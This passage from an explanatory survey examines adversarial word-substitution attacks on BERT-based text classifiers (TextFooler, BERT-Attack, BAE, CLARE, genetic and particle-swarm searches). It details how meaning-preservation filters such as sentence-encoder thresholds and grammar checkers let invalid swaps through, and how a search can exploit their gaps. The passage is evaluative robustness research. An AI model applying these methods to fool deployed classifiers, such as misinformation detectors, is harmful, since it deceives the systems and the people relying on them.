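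| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 1.43 |
| TextFooler with a language-model filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 1.07 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.25 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 |

The masked-model attacks are more fluent, as expected, but by less than the last column suggests. TextFooler makes over eight times as many errors per text as CLARE, but it also changes almost four times as many words. Per changed word, it makes about twice as many errors as either masked-model attack. The perplexity scores are also somewhat biased towards those two attacks, since one language model is likely to give high probabilities to words that another has proposed.

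In another of their experiments, CLARE ran without the probability threshold, so it could use less likely candidates. Its success rate rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, but the perplexity of the text it produced nearly doubled to 162.8, and the text's similarity to the original fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

### Fitting the gap and keeping the meaning

Li and colleagues illustrate the central weakness of hiding the original word with the sentence "I like the cat". With "cat" hidden, the model gets "I like the ___", and "I like the dog" would be just as fluent. Both sentences give the model the same input once the noun is hidden, so they must also produce the same ranked list of replacements. In the same way, "the food was good" and "the food was bad" both become "the food was ___", and Garg and Ramakrishnan warn that BERT may offer "bad" as a replacement for "good".

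A masked language model ranks words by how well they fit a gap in a sentence, and a word with an opposite or unrelated meaning can fit as well as a synonym. The best-fitting words reliably preserve the original meaning only when the rest of the sentence leaves few options, as in "she was so tired that she fell ___". The words that an attack targets are usually the hardest to infer from context, because they express the reviewer's opinion, which the rest of the sentence may not reveal.

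BERT-Attack leaves the original word in the input, so its list of candidates depends on that word. Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, observed that masked input tends to give words that suit the context but can be far from the original in meaning, while unmasked input gives mostly synonyms and other forms of the same word. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that combine images and text, rejects masked-model candidates because they "rely solely on context" and uses counter-fitted vectors instead. That objection is accurate for BAE and CLARE but too strong for BERT-Attack, which also uses the original word. *HQA-VLAttack* uses BERT-Attack's method for words that have no counter-fitted vector.

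Even with unmasked input, the probability doesn't measure synonymy. In one of BERT-Attack's published examples, the attack changed the end of a film review from "i highly recommend it" to "i inordinately recommend it", and the classifier's label went from positive to negative. "Inordinately" means excessively, so the new phrase suggests that the reviewer recommends the film more than it deserves. The rest of the review is full of praise, so the correct label is still positive and the classifier is wrong. But the replacement is a poor synonym, and hardly anyone would write "inordinately recommend".

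In a textual entailment example, BERT-Attack changed "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". Both words fit the sentence, but the change alters the claim about how many rooms have balconies. Li and colleagues describe examples like this as consistent in meaning with the originals, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that the candidates are sometimes antonyms or irrelevant words.

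CLARE's changes can be subtler. In a story about a failed spell, it changed "nothing happened" to "nothing unexpected happened". The classifier was judging how the story related to the statement "She became frustrated when the spell didn't work", and its answer changed from neutral to contradiction. The insertion is fluent, but it removes the clearest sign that the spell had failed. The new text could describe a spell that worked as planned, so contradiction is a more reasonable answer for it than for the original.

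Replacements that fit the context can still change a text's meaning, and human ratings of a later attack show how often this can happen. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, masked the word to be replaced and took candidates from RoBERTa. They also let the attack delete words. On a fact-checking dataset, the attack fooled a RoBERTa classifier in almost every case, and the altered texts had an average similarity to the originals of 0.84 on an automatic measure. People rated a sample of the altered fact-checking texts, nearly all from attacks on that classifier, and judged that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.

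Fazla and colleagues attribute part of the 63% to the masked language model and much of the nonsense to word deletion. The test was hard because the classifier had already been trained on adversarial examples and because changing one detail can make a true claim false. The 7% is therefore not an estimate for film reviews, but it is strong evidence that a replacement can be fluent and have a high similarity score and still change the meaning.

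A replacement can also make the meaning vaguer without reversing it. *SLAM* (2026) tested whether replacing words removes a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, from text written by a language model. It reports that BERT's top predictions tend to be common words that are fluent but less specific than the originals. Scores from a program trained to rate text quality fell more with BERT's replacements than with random WordNet synonyms. However, the BERT version also replaced more words, so the result doesn't show that each replacement was worse.

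### The antonym filter

BERT-Attack and BAE both remove antonyms from the candidate set when the task is sentiment classification. Li and colleagues explain that they do this because BERT "does not distinguish synonyms and antonyms". Both papers cite the counter-fitting work as their source for telling synonyms from antonyms. The filter can stop an attack from replacing "good" with "bad", a change that would make the victim's new label correct and the attack meaningless.

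It misses several other kinds of change:

- **Words that weaken or distort an opinion.** "Decent" is not an antonym of "great", and "inordinately" is not an antonym of "highly".
- **Unrelated words.** "Dog" is not an antonym of "cat".
- **Opposites that no list contains.** The lists behind counter-fitting have only about one antonym pair for every six words. A filter that relies on them can't recognise most opposites directly.
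- **Inserted negatives.** Inserting "never" can reverse a sentence without replacing any word with its antonym. BAE also removes stop words from its predictions, which blocks "not", but the standard list doesn't include "never".

The filter also applies only to sentiment tasks. Changing "profits rose" to "profits fell" in a news item reverses its meaning, but the correct topic label is still business. In textual entailment, an antonym can change the correct label too, so limiting the filter to sentiment tasks is hard to justify.

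### What a list of 30 candidates contains

Chiang and Lee compared candidate replacements from three sources for words that TextFooler had changed in AG's News items when it fooled a BERT classifier. For each word they made three lists of 30 candidates, one from counter-fitted vectors, one from BERT with the word masked, and one from BERT with the sentence intact. They removed punctuation and word fragments from BERT's lists and reduced some predictions to their base forms, so that "defines" could count as a match for "define". They then compared the candidates with WordNet. The table gives the average number per list.

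| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word masked | BERT, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense used | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

When the word was masked, about one in 12 of BERT's lists contained a same-sense synonym. This rose to one in seven when the word was left visible, compared with one in four or five for the counter-fitted vectors. The two BERT methods also returned antonyms almost as often as same-sense synonyms, while the counter-fitted vectors returned none. Few of the changed words in a topic dataset have a clear opposite, so lists for the adjectives in film reviews might well contain more antonyms.

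The comparison favours the counter-fitted vectors a little, because TextFooler can only change words that have neighbours in those vectors. It also relies on a program to identify word senses, with the same uncertainty as in the audit of PWWS. The candidates had not yet been filtered, so the comparison doesn't measure what share of the final replacements is bad.

The figure of 27 to 29 unrelated-looking words also needs careful interpretation, because many words have only one or two synonyms in a given sense. WordNet lists only "commend" as a synonym for "recommend" in the sense of praising, so even a perfect method would have to fill the other 29 places with something else. A fairer test would measure how often a list contains the available synonyms and how high it ranks them. The count does show that lists of 30 to 50 words are far too long for strict synonymy.

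### Acceptable words that WordNet doesn't list

Chiang and Lee consider most words outside WordNet's synonym sets invalid replacements. They didn't ask human raters about those words, though they say doing so would be interesting. They print lists of candidates for the reader to judge instead.

The lists support that claim for masked input, where many of BERT's suggestions would change the meaning of the text. In the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", its suggestions for the hidden word "private" include "google", "ukrainian", "baltimore" and "donald", and those for "team" include "helicopter" and "planet".

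The unmasked lists are more mixed. For "sets", they include "determines" and "specifies", which are close in meaning, but also "announces". WordNet doesn't list "announce" as a synonym of "set", since setting a date and announcing it are different acts. But according to the story under the headline, the team "has officially announced the first launch date", so "Second Private Team Announces Launch Date" would be an accurate headline. The lists also contain "weekend" and "boat" as replacements for "team".

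In a news item about talks with Qualcomm over "a network the chipmaker is building", CLARE merged "the chipmaker" into "Qualcomm". No dictionary would list the two as synonyms, but here they refer to the same company. In the same text, CLARE also changed "live television" to "cable television". Limiting replacements to WordNet synonyms would rule out both changes, although only the second changes the meaning.

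ConCat, a method from Vladika and colleagues, gives RoBERTa the complete sentence followed by a copy with the target word masked, so the original word is still in the model's input when it fills the gap. They added checks based on WordNet because ConCat still proposed antonyms and wrong word forms. They then asked 21 colleagues fluent in English to choose the most suitable replacements from candidates supplied by ConCat, an older BERT method, and a benchmark written by human annotators.

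When the original word was visible and the choice was between single words, 61.9% of answers picked ConCat's word and 25.4% picked the annotators' first choice. These percentages can overlap because two sources can share a word. When the original word was hidden, the annotators' words were picked slightly more often than ConCat's (41.0% compared with 38.4%). This suggests that ConCat's advantage didn't come only from how well its words fit the sentence, though the two conditions used different sentences.

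So words from outside a reference list can be good replacements, and Chiang and Lee's "none of these" category must contain some. The survey doesn't show how many, because the respondents were the researchers' own colleagues and judged suitability rather than sameness of meaning. They also chose only among each method's best candidates, whereas an attack can use any candidate that passes its filters, even one near the bottom of a list of 30, and favors those that disturb the classifier most.

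Another experiment shows why a correct label is not enough to establish that word replacements preserved a text's meaning. Vladika and colleagues replaced different shares of the words in AG's News and trained a classifier on each version. Accuracy was 88.4% with the original texts and 83.0% when ConCat had replaced all the words, although average similarity to the originals had fallen to about 0.60. A classifier can evidently still identify a news item's topic after changes that few people would call synonym substitution.

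### Replacements from large language models

An attacker can get around the central weakness by asking a large generative model for words with the same meaning instead of words that fit a gap. *Conceptizer* (2026) uses this method, although not for an attack. It gives Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B a sentence with one word marked and asks each for up to 15 single words that could replace it in that sentence, with the same meaning and grammatical form and no direct antonyms. The prompt also encourages looser near-synonyms, because a third model, gpt-oss-120B, then judges the candidates.

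This division of work is sensible because the first two models supply more options than a lexicon would, and the judge can reject a word for its meaning, which BERT's probabilities don't allow. But the judge's errors would matter more in an attack than in ordinary use. If one in 20 of the words it accepts were bad, ten accepted candidates would include at least one bad word about 40% of the time, and the attack would choose that word whenever it had the largest effect on the classifier.

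Another approach leaves the whole rewrite to a language model. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses one such method, Self-Fool Word Sub, as a baseline. The method instructs the model to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning, then has the same model classify the result. If the label doesn't change, it tries again, up to 20 times. Here, too, repeated attempts favour rewrites that change the label, including those that don't keep the meaning.

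*LBA* (2026), a study of hard-label attacks with few queries, uses GPT-4o to assess finished texts instead of single words. The model checks whether an attack succeeded by altering the original meaning and whether the text is fluent. HQA-Attack's fluency score was 49.8% on one dataset and 13.1% on another. Human evaluators classified the texts, so their accuracy measures only whether the label was preserved.

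None of these results shows that human readers find the meaning better preserved when a large model proposes the words. Approval by another model may reflect errors that the two models share, and a class label can stay correct even when the meaning changes a lot. A direct test would run the same attack on the same sentences, once with replacements from BERT and once with replacements from a large model, and ask raters whether each altered sentence means the same as the original.

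## Filters meant to protect meaning and grammar

A list of 30 to 50 candidates usually contains at most one or two real synonyms, so an attack relies on its filters to reject the rest. The table lists the six common types of filter, the assumption behind each, and a change each can let through.

| Filter | What it requires | Assumption | A change that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-vector cosine | The vectors of the old and new word point in similar directions | Words with close vectors mean the same | "market" to "marketed" |
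| Sentence-encoder cosine | The vectors of the two texts point in similar directions | Texts with close vectors say the same thing | "Singapore" to "Malaysia" |
| Part of speech | Both words belong to the same word class | A word of the same class fits the sentence | "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike" |
| Grammar checker | The new text has no more errors than the original | The checker recognises the errors that attacks make | "IBM to hire" to "IBM to hires" |
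| Perplexity | A language model finds the new text likely enough | Likely text is natural text | "profits rose" to "profits fell" |
| Cap on changed words | Only a certain share of the words may change | Few changes mean little change in meaning | "great" to "terrible" |

Some attacks limit the distance between word vectors instead of the cosine. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so the genetic attack's limit of 0.5 on the squared distance is the same as a minimum cosine of 0.75. To compare whole texts, most attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which turns a text into a vector of 512 numbers.

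The usual grammar checker is LanguageTool, an open-source program with thousands of hand-written rules. It also uses statistics to find unusual word sequences and a language model to find commonly confused words. When Morris and colleagues ran it on texts produced without a grammar filter, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more detected errors than the originals. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural, which rose from 20 cases to 294 across 3,115 altered texts.

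A cap on the number of changed words is the weakest check on meaning. BERT-Attack's 40% cap allows 17 changes in a 43-word news item, but a single change can reverse the meaning of a short review. TextFooler reduces that risk slightly by not replacing words on its stop-word list. In TextAttack's version, the list includes "not", "never" and "cannot" but omits "hardly".

### Thresholds for sentence similarity

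*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) lists the following minimum similarities for four attacks. The angles are calculated from the cosines.

| Attack | Minimum cosine between sentence vectors | Largest angle allowed | Other limit listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 28.6° | Word-vector cosine of at least 0.5 |
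| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 78.5° | At most 40% of words changed |
| BAE | 0.936 | 20.6° | None |
| PWWS | None | No limit | None |

TextFooler's threshold also appears as 0.841, which is the same limit expressed as angular similarity. With θ for the angle in radians:

angular similarity = 1 − θ/π

A value of 0.841 gives θ = π × (1 − 0.841) = 0.5, and cos(0.5) = 0.878.

The limit of 0.5 radians seems to come from a programming mistake. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, the original TextFooler code left out the division by π and required 1 − θ to be at least 0.5. This made the filter much stricter, because with the division, a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed any angle up to 90 degrees (a cosine of zero).

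BAE's threshold of 0.936 may also have begun as an angular similarity, since it equals 1 − 0.2/π to three decimals. If so, the matching cosine would be 0.980, and using 0.936 as a cosine makes the filter looser.

Sources also differ on BERT-Attack's threshold. Chiang and Lee write that it varies by dataset and is never higher than 0.7. They give 0.7 for CLARE and 0.98 for the stricter version of TextFooler.

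The threshold can matter more than which attack is used. BERT-Attack and BAE both take candidates from BERT, but in Hauser and colleagues' tests on AG's News, BERT-Attack succeeded on 79.4% of texts and BAE on 14.3%. The threshold probably explains only part of this gap, because the two attacks also use BERT differently.

### A window of 15 words

TextFooler and BAE compare only the replaced word and the seven words on either side with the same stretch of the earlier text. This makes the check more sensitive to a single swap than comparing whole 215-word texts would, because the swap changes one word in 15. Chiang and Lee found that similarities are even higher when the encoder receives the whole text.

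Each check covers only a window of the text, so the filter never measures the combined effect of changes spread across every paragraph of a long review. It also misses evidence outside the window about what a word means, such as an earlier sentence that shows which kind of "bank" a news item is about.

TextAttack's version of TextFooler skips the similarity test for any text with fewer words than the window, and many of the one-sentence reviews in MR are that short. In one of them, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and the label went from negative to positive. The review has eight words, so under this rule the encoder would not have compared the two versions.

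### How small losses add up

Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler's similarity check compares the new text with the original, but in their pseudocode it compares the new text with X_adv, the text as altered so far. There, the attack uses the original only at the end, to choose among several candidates that all change the label.

TextAttack's code follows the pseudocode by setting `compare_against_original=False`, but Chiang and Lee list TextFooler as comparing with the original and BAE as comparing with the previous version. It is easy to make TextAttack compare with the original instead by changing the setting to True. TextAttack's *Example 6 Chinese Attack.ipynb* does this, with a minimum cosine of 0.9.

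When each version only has to resemble the previous one, the permitted losses accumulate. Suppose every replacement turns the text's vector by the full 0.5 radians allowed. If each turn is at right angles to the path so far, the cosines multiply, and the similarity to the original falls to 0.878⁴, or 0.59, after four replacements. After nine, about the average for TextFooler on AG's News, it is 0.31. If all the turns go in the same direction, three replacements reduce it to 0.07. Real losses are usually smaller, because most swaps don't use the full allowance and many fall in different windows.

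The news item about painkillers shows how far a text can drift from the original. TextFooler changed "painkillers" to "sedatives" and "major" to "enormous", and turned "should not be prescribed" into "planned not be planned". A reader who compared only the last two versions would miss most of these changes.

Jin and colleagues also report an average similarity of 0.57 between the finished texts and the originals for BERT on AG's News. If this is a cosine, as their description implies, it is far below the 0.878 required at each step and looks like strong evidence of drift in meaning.

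However, the two numbers may be on different scales. If the average comes from the function that left out the division by π, 0.57 means an angle of 0.43 radians and a cosine of 0.91. This seems more likely because all five reported averages for BERT on classification datasets are above 0.5, the threshold on that scale. A cosine of 0.57 would also be surprisingly low for texts that still share more than three quarters of their words, judging by the tests of sentence encoders below. The 0.57 therefore doesn't establish how much similarity TextFooler loses through drift. Someone with the altered texts can settle this by computing the cosine between each finished text and its original.

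### What happens when a filter is removed or added

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT with and without the sentence-similarity filter. The similarities below are on the scale they reported.

| Dataset | Accuracy after attack, with / without filter | Words changed | Queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% / 6.2% | 16.7% / 14.8% | 166 / 131 | 0.65 / 0.58 |
| IMDB | 13.6% / 11.2% | 6.1% / 4.0% | 1,134 / 884 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
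| SNLI | 4.0% / 3.6% | 18.5% / 18.3% | 60 / 57 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
| MNLI | 9.6% / 7.9% | 15.2% / 14.5% | 78 / 70 | 0.57 / 0.56 |

On MR, removing the filter raises the attack's success rate from 86.6% to 92.8%, so the filter prevents only about one success in 15. Jin and colleagues conclude that the filter effectively removes irrelevant words, but they measure similarity with the same encoder that the filter uses. Filtering with an encoder will raise the similarity scores from that encoder, whether or not the meaning is better preserved.

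The filter made almost no difference on SNLI, where the attacked sentences average eight words. Jin and colleagues say this is because the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short texts. Another possible reason is that their code skipped the check for short texts, as TextAttack's version does.

Morris and colleagues made a stricter version of TextFooler that requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between word vectors and a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and rejects new grammatical errors. They then removed filters one at a time. The table gives the success rates against BERT.

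| Dataset | All filters | Without sentence encoder | Without word-vector cosine | Without grammar checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 10.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% | 11.6% |
| IMDB | 13.9% | 45.0% | 87.1% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 5.3% | 22.9% | 74.6% | 5.8% |
| SNLI | 7.2% | 31.2% | 69.8% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 14.3% | 44.4% | 82.7% | 15.4% |

The word-vector filter reduces the attack's success rate much more than the grammar checker does. Without the word-vector filter, a seemingly strict minimum sentence similarity of 0.98 and a grammar checker still let the attack succeed on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than the 85.0% for the original TextFooler. On Yelp, these two filters lowered the success rate from 93.2% to 74.6%. Long reviews offer many words to try, so the attack has many chances to find swaps that barely change the encoder's similarity score.

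Hauser and colleagues took three attacks that had no minimum word-vector similarity and required a cosine of at least 0.5 between each original word and its replacement. They tested the attacks on BERT classifiers and, for Yelp, used only reviews of fewer than 80 words.

| Attack | AG's News, before | AG's News, with word filter | Yelp, before | Yelp, with word filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 65.0% | 16.4% | 92.2% | 33.3% |
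| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 20.7% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 0.3% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

TextFooler, which already has this filter, succeeded on 85.0% of the news items and 90.5% of the reviews. It has an advantage here because it takes its candidates from the same vectors that the filter uses. The large drops for the other attacks show that most of their successes needed at least one word whose vector was far from the original's. They don't show that all those words were bad, because the filter would probably also reject replacements that are correct only in context, such as "Qualcomm" for "the chipmaker" in the earlier example from CLARE.

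### What word-vector cosine can separate

A high rejection rate is useful only if the filter rejects the right words. Chiang and Lee tested this on the words that TextFooler had changed in AG's News items. For each word, they collected synonyms that matched its sense in the text, which they counted as valid replacements, and several kinds of invalid replacement. They measured how well a cosine threshold separated the valid replacements from each invalid kind.

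Chiang and Lee measure a filter by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted words that are valid, and recall is the share of valid words that the filter accepts. The area summarises both over all possible thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1.0, and they give 0.5 as the score for guessing.

| Valid synonyms compared with | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
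| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random frequent words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter is good at rejecting antonyms and unrelated words but poor at distinguishing word senses. It does worse than chance on word forms, which confirms that a higher threshold favours wrong forms such as "marketed" over valid synonyms.

The 0.980 score for antonyms may be too high. Counter-fitting and Chiang and Lee's test both used antonym pairs from WordNet, so some pairs were probably in both lists. The score could be lower for opposites that the lists don't contain, such as "hardly memorable" and "truly memorable".

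### Sentence encoders and invalid swaps

To test sentence encoders, Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten of the words that TextFooler had changed in each news item, all with the same kind of replacement. They then compared the result with the original, using USE with the 15-word window.

Similarity fell as the number of replacements grew, but the kind of replacement made surprisingly little difference. Antonyms scored about the same as synonyms, whether or not the synonyms matched the original word's sense. Other forms of the same word scored highest. Even with random frequent words, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, so a typical text of that kind would pass both CLARE's threshold of 0.7 and BERT-Attack's threshold of 0.2.

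Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the scores for valid and invalid swaps overlap heavily. A threshold high enough to reject most antonyms would also reject most synonyms. Chen and colleagues' recent chain of hard-label attacks required a similarity of at least 0.9 and still accepted "coldly are now two signs".

When Hauser and colleagues asked people to rate individual swaps, those with higher word and sentence similarity scores were more likely to get a good rating. A filter based on these scores can therefore improve the average swap while still accepting many bad ones.

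Much of the encoders' weakness comes from their training. An encoder learns to place texts on the same subject close together, and two texts that share 14 of 15 words nearly always have the same subject. Chiang and Lee point out that most encoders were never trained to distinguish texts with so much overlap. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) blame the use of context as a training signal. Part of USE's training is to predict a sentence from those around it, and "the film was good" and "the film was bad" can appear in similar surroundings, which is also why word vectors place opposites close together.

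BERTScore, another common measure, has a related problem. It matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, using BERT's vectors, and averages the results. *Breaking the Reviewer*, a 2025 study of automated peer review, still relied on it. The study reports that BERT-Attack changed 13.6% of the words in the affected sentences, with a BERTScore of 0.983, and describes most of the changes as faithful in meaning. But if the unchanged words matched perfectly, the changed words needed an average score of only about 0.87 to produce that result. Without scores for antonyms and random words to compare it with, it is hard to judge from 0.983 how well the changes preserved meaning.

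### What a grammar checker misses

Chiang and Lee tested LanguageTool on 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to a wrong form, for example turning "Michael Phelps won the gold medal" into "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal". LanguageTool then found an average of 0.97 errors per text.

The filter rejects a text if LanguageTool finds even one new error, so it may still reject a text with several wrong verb forms. But an attack normally changes one word at a time. If LanguageTool misses about three quarters of wrong verb forms, an attack that can choose from a few of them will usually find one that passes.

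Morris and colleagues measured new grammatical errors with LanguageTool, the same program they used as a filter, so the stricter TextFooler's reported rate of 0% means only that LanguageTool found none. They also note that LanguageTool has trouble with the MR dataset, whose texts are all in lower case with spaces around the punctuation.

### Why a search makes errors more common

A filter that works well on ordinary text can fail when a search keeps submitting candidates to it. Suppose a list of 50 candidates contains two good replacements and 48 bad ones, and the filter accepts 90% of the good words and 10% of the bad ones. On average, 1.8 good words and 4.8 bad ones pass, so nearly three quarters of the accepted words are bad. The attack then picks the accepted word that most affects the classifier, and that word is more likely to change the opinion or the topic.

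An attack can also target the encoder directly. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) replaces words with antonyms from WordNet and looks for texts that the encoder still rates as similar. With S for the encoder's similarity, the attack succeeds when

number of changed words ≥ γ and S(x, x_adv) ≥ ε

A text that meets both conditions should be a false positive, because its words now mean the opposite but the encoder still rates the meaning as the same. GPT-2 must also assign the new words a high probability in their context, which keeps the text fairly fluent. The attack uses beam search, which suits cases where few possible texts qualify.

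The criterion fails when two antonyms cancel each other out. If "the good guys win" becomes "the bad guys lose", a high score is correct. Chiang and Lee add that attacks on an encoder may change different words than attacks on a classifier, so they tested only positions that TextFooler had used. Someone choosing a threshold can still run a quick test by swapping single words for their antonyms in texts from the intended dataset. If the altered texts regularly pass, the filter doesn't protect meaning in that dataset.

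### Better filters

An encoder that ranks higher on general benchmarks isn't necessarily a better filter, and its training data seems to matter more. Chiang and Lee repeated their test with two of the strongest encoders in a popular library, one of them trained on a billion pairs of texts, and neither could separate valid from invalid swaps. Two smaller models, fine-tuned only on human similarity ratings for sentence pairs, were better at telling antonyms from synonyms, although the publishers of one, based on DistilBERT, had marked it as outdated because of its low general quality. That model still couldn't tell the right sense of a word from the wrong one.

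Chiang and Lee recommend encoders such as DiffCSE, whose training makes the sentence vector sensitive to small edits. During training, a masked language model replaces some words in a sentence, and a second network uses the original sentence's vector to help find the replacements. The vector must therefore record details that an ordinary encoder could ignore. This addresses the right weakness, but a filter must also judge whether a change matters, so that it accepts "film" for "movie" and rejects "bad" for "good".

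Herel and colleagues built an encoder for attacks, the Semantics-Preserving-Encoder. It runs a text through seven small classifiers trained on labelled data, including data on sentiment, emotion, textual entailment and types of programming question. It then averages their internal vectors:

e(S) = (C₁(S) + ... + C₇(S)) / 7

The filter accepts a text if the cosine between the two averages is above 0.95. "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" have opposite labels in the sentiment data, so their vectors should be far apart.

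Herel and colleagues report 1.2 to 5.1 times as many successful attacks with their encoder as with other encoders, counting only texts that human raters considered similar in meaning to the original. Their encoder is also much faster than USE. However, two of the seven classifiers were trained on movie and restaurant reviews, and two of the four test datasets also contain such reviews. The method is likely to work best for distinctions that its training labels cover. Changing "pie" to "cheese" doesn't affect sentiment, so it might easily pass the filter.

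A filter built from classifiers may also reject valid adversarial examples. If its classifiers share a weakness with the victim classifier, a harmless synonym that misleads the victim may shift their vectors too. Rejecting these examples would make the victim look more robust than it is.

Stricter thresholds make attacks succeed much less often, and Herel and colleagues present their encoder as a way to avoid this. The drop isn't a fault if the rejected texts had changed their meaning. But Hauser and colleagues also found acceptable swaps below the strict thresholds, so an encoder that recovered them would be a real improvement.

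Filtering by word sense would address an error that neither cosine filter handles well. For WordNet candidates, this mostly means choosing the right synonym set, as Chiang and Lee recommend. Words from BERT or an embedding would need a separate judgement in context, and any mistake in identifying the sense would carry over into the filter.

A large language model can make that judgement without a fixed list of senses. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes a system in which one model rewrites a text and another rates its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the rating is below a threshold, the first model tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Raising the threshold keeps the texts closer to the original but lowers the success rate, as it does with an encoder.

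The rating model can detect that "bad" reverses "good", which USE often can't. But its ratings also guide the next attempt, so the rewriting model can learn which changes the rating model misses. This could happen even if the ratings agree well with people's on ordinary sentence pairs, so they need checking against human judgements of the texts that the attack finally accepts.

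## Searching for a combination that changes the label

If ten words have 30 candidate replacements each, and each word can also stay unchanged, an attacker can choose among 31^10 texts, or about 8 × 10^14. Submitting them all at a thousand queries per second would take about 26,000 years, so an attack needs a search method that finds a label-changing text after testing a tiny fraction of them.

The searches in this section use soft-label feedback. Yoo and colleagues score an altered text x′ by

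score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′)

where F_y is the probability of the correct class. The formula doesn't include meaning, which the search leaves to the candidate sets and the filters.

### Greedy search and beam search

TextFooler uses a ranked greedy search. It goes through the words in order of importance, replacing each with the candidate that most lowers the correct class's probability, and stops when the label changes. If no candidate lowers the probability, it leaves the word unchanged. It never goes back to an earlier word.

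Choosing swaps one word at a time saves queries, but the best swap for one word may not belong to the best pair. Suppose the classifier initially gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. One candidate for the top-ranked word lowers it to 0.70 and another to 0.75, so the search keeps the first. The best swap for the next word then lowers the probability to 0.55, which leaves the label unchanged. That swap might have lowered it to 0.45 and changed the label if combined with the rejected candidate, but the search never tests that pair.

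Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several texts at once:

1. Test every candidate at every position in the original text.
2. If no text changes the label, keep the b texts with the highest scores. The number b is the beam width.
3. Test every further swap in each of those texts, and again keep the best b.
4. Stop when a text changes the label or no swaps remain.

In the example, if no other text scored higher, a beam width of two would keep both candidates for the top word and find the successful pair. A beam width of one gives plain greedy search, which needs no ranking because it considers every position at every step.

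### The genetic attack

The genetic attack builds up combinations by mixing altered texts. Alzantot and colleagues used a population of 60:

1. **Start.** Make 60 altered texts with one swap each. For each swap, the attack draws a word at random and looks up its eight nearest neighbours. It drops those that are too distant, keeps the four that a language model finds most suitable in context, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.
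2. **Score.** Submit each text. If the best one has the wrong label, stop.
3. **Select.** Copy the best text unchanged into the next generation. Draw pairs of parents for the other 59 places, favouring texts that give the wrong label a higher probability.
4. **Cross over.** Build a child from each pair by taking each word from one parent or the other with equal probability.
5. **Mutate.** Make one more swap in each child, as in step 1, and return to step 2.

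If one parent has a useful swap at its third word and the other has one at its ninth, crossover can produce a child with both. But the combination may fail a filter that each swap passes alone. According to Yoo and colleagues, the original code doesn't check the filters again after crossover, so they added that check to their version.

The genetic attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews and changed 14.7% of the words. A simpler baseline that makes the same kind of swap repeatedly in a single text succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words. But the baseline picks which words to replace at random, so the comparison doesn't show that a genetic search beats a greedy search with a good ranking.

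### Particle swarm search

Particle swarm optimisation was inspired by flocking birds. In the version by Zang and colleagues, each of 60 particles is an altered text that starts with one random word swap. The program records the best text each particle has reached and the best any particle has reached. If no text has the wrong label, each particle copies some words from those two records and may receive another random swap before the next round.

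A number called the velocity controls the copying. For word d, with x_d as the particle's current word, p_d as the word in its own best text and g_d as the word in the swarm's best text, the update is

v_d ← ωv_d + (1 − ω)[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)]

The value of I is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search. The probability of copying a word is 1 / (1 + e^(−v_d)).

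The signs in this formula look reversed. If the current word differs from both records, v_d moves towards −2 and the probability of copying moves towards 12%. If the words already match, copying becomes more likely but changes nothing. Swapping the signs would draw the particles towards the best texts, as intended, so the formula probably contains a misprint.

Early in the search, particles move more often towards their own best text, and later they move more often towards the swarm's. The probability of an extra random swap is max(0, 1 − 2E/D), where E is the number of changed words and D is the length of the text. The probability is 80% when 10% of the words have changed, and zero at 50%. This limits random changes, but the limit is loose if the aim is to preserve meaning.

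The table shows what each search does when no single swap changes the label. It also gives Yoo and colleagues' estimates of how the number of queries grows with the number of words (W), candidates per word (T), population size (p) and number of rounds (g).

| Search | What it does next | Queries grow with |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy | Keeps the most effective swap for this word and goes to the next word | W × T |
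| Plain greedy | Keeps the most effective swap anywhere and tests all positions again | W² × T |
| Beam | Keeps the best b texts and extends each one | b × W² × T |
| Genetic | Mixes the better texts and adds random swaps | g × p × T |
| Particle swarm | Moves texts towards the best ones and adds random swaps | g × p × W × T |

### A complete greedy run

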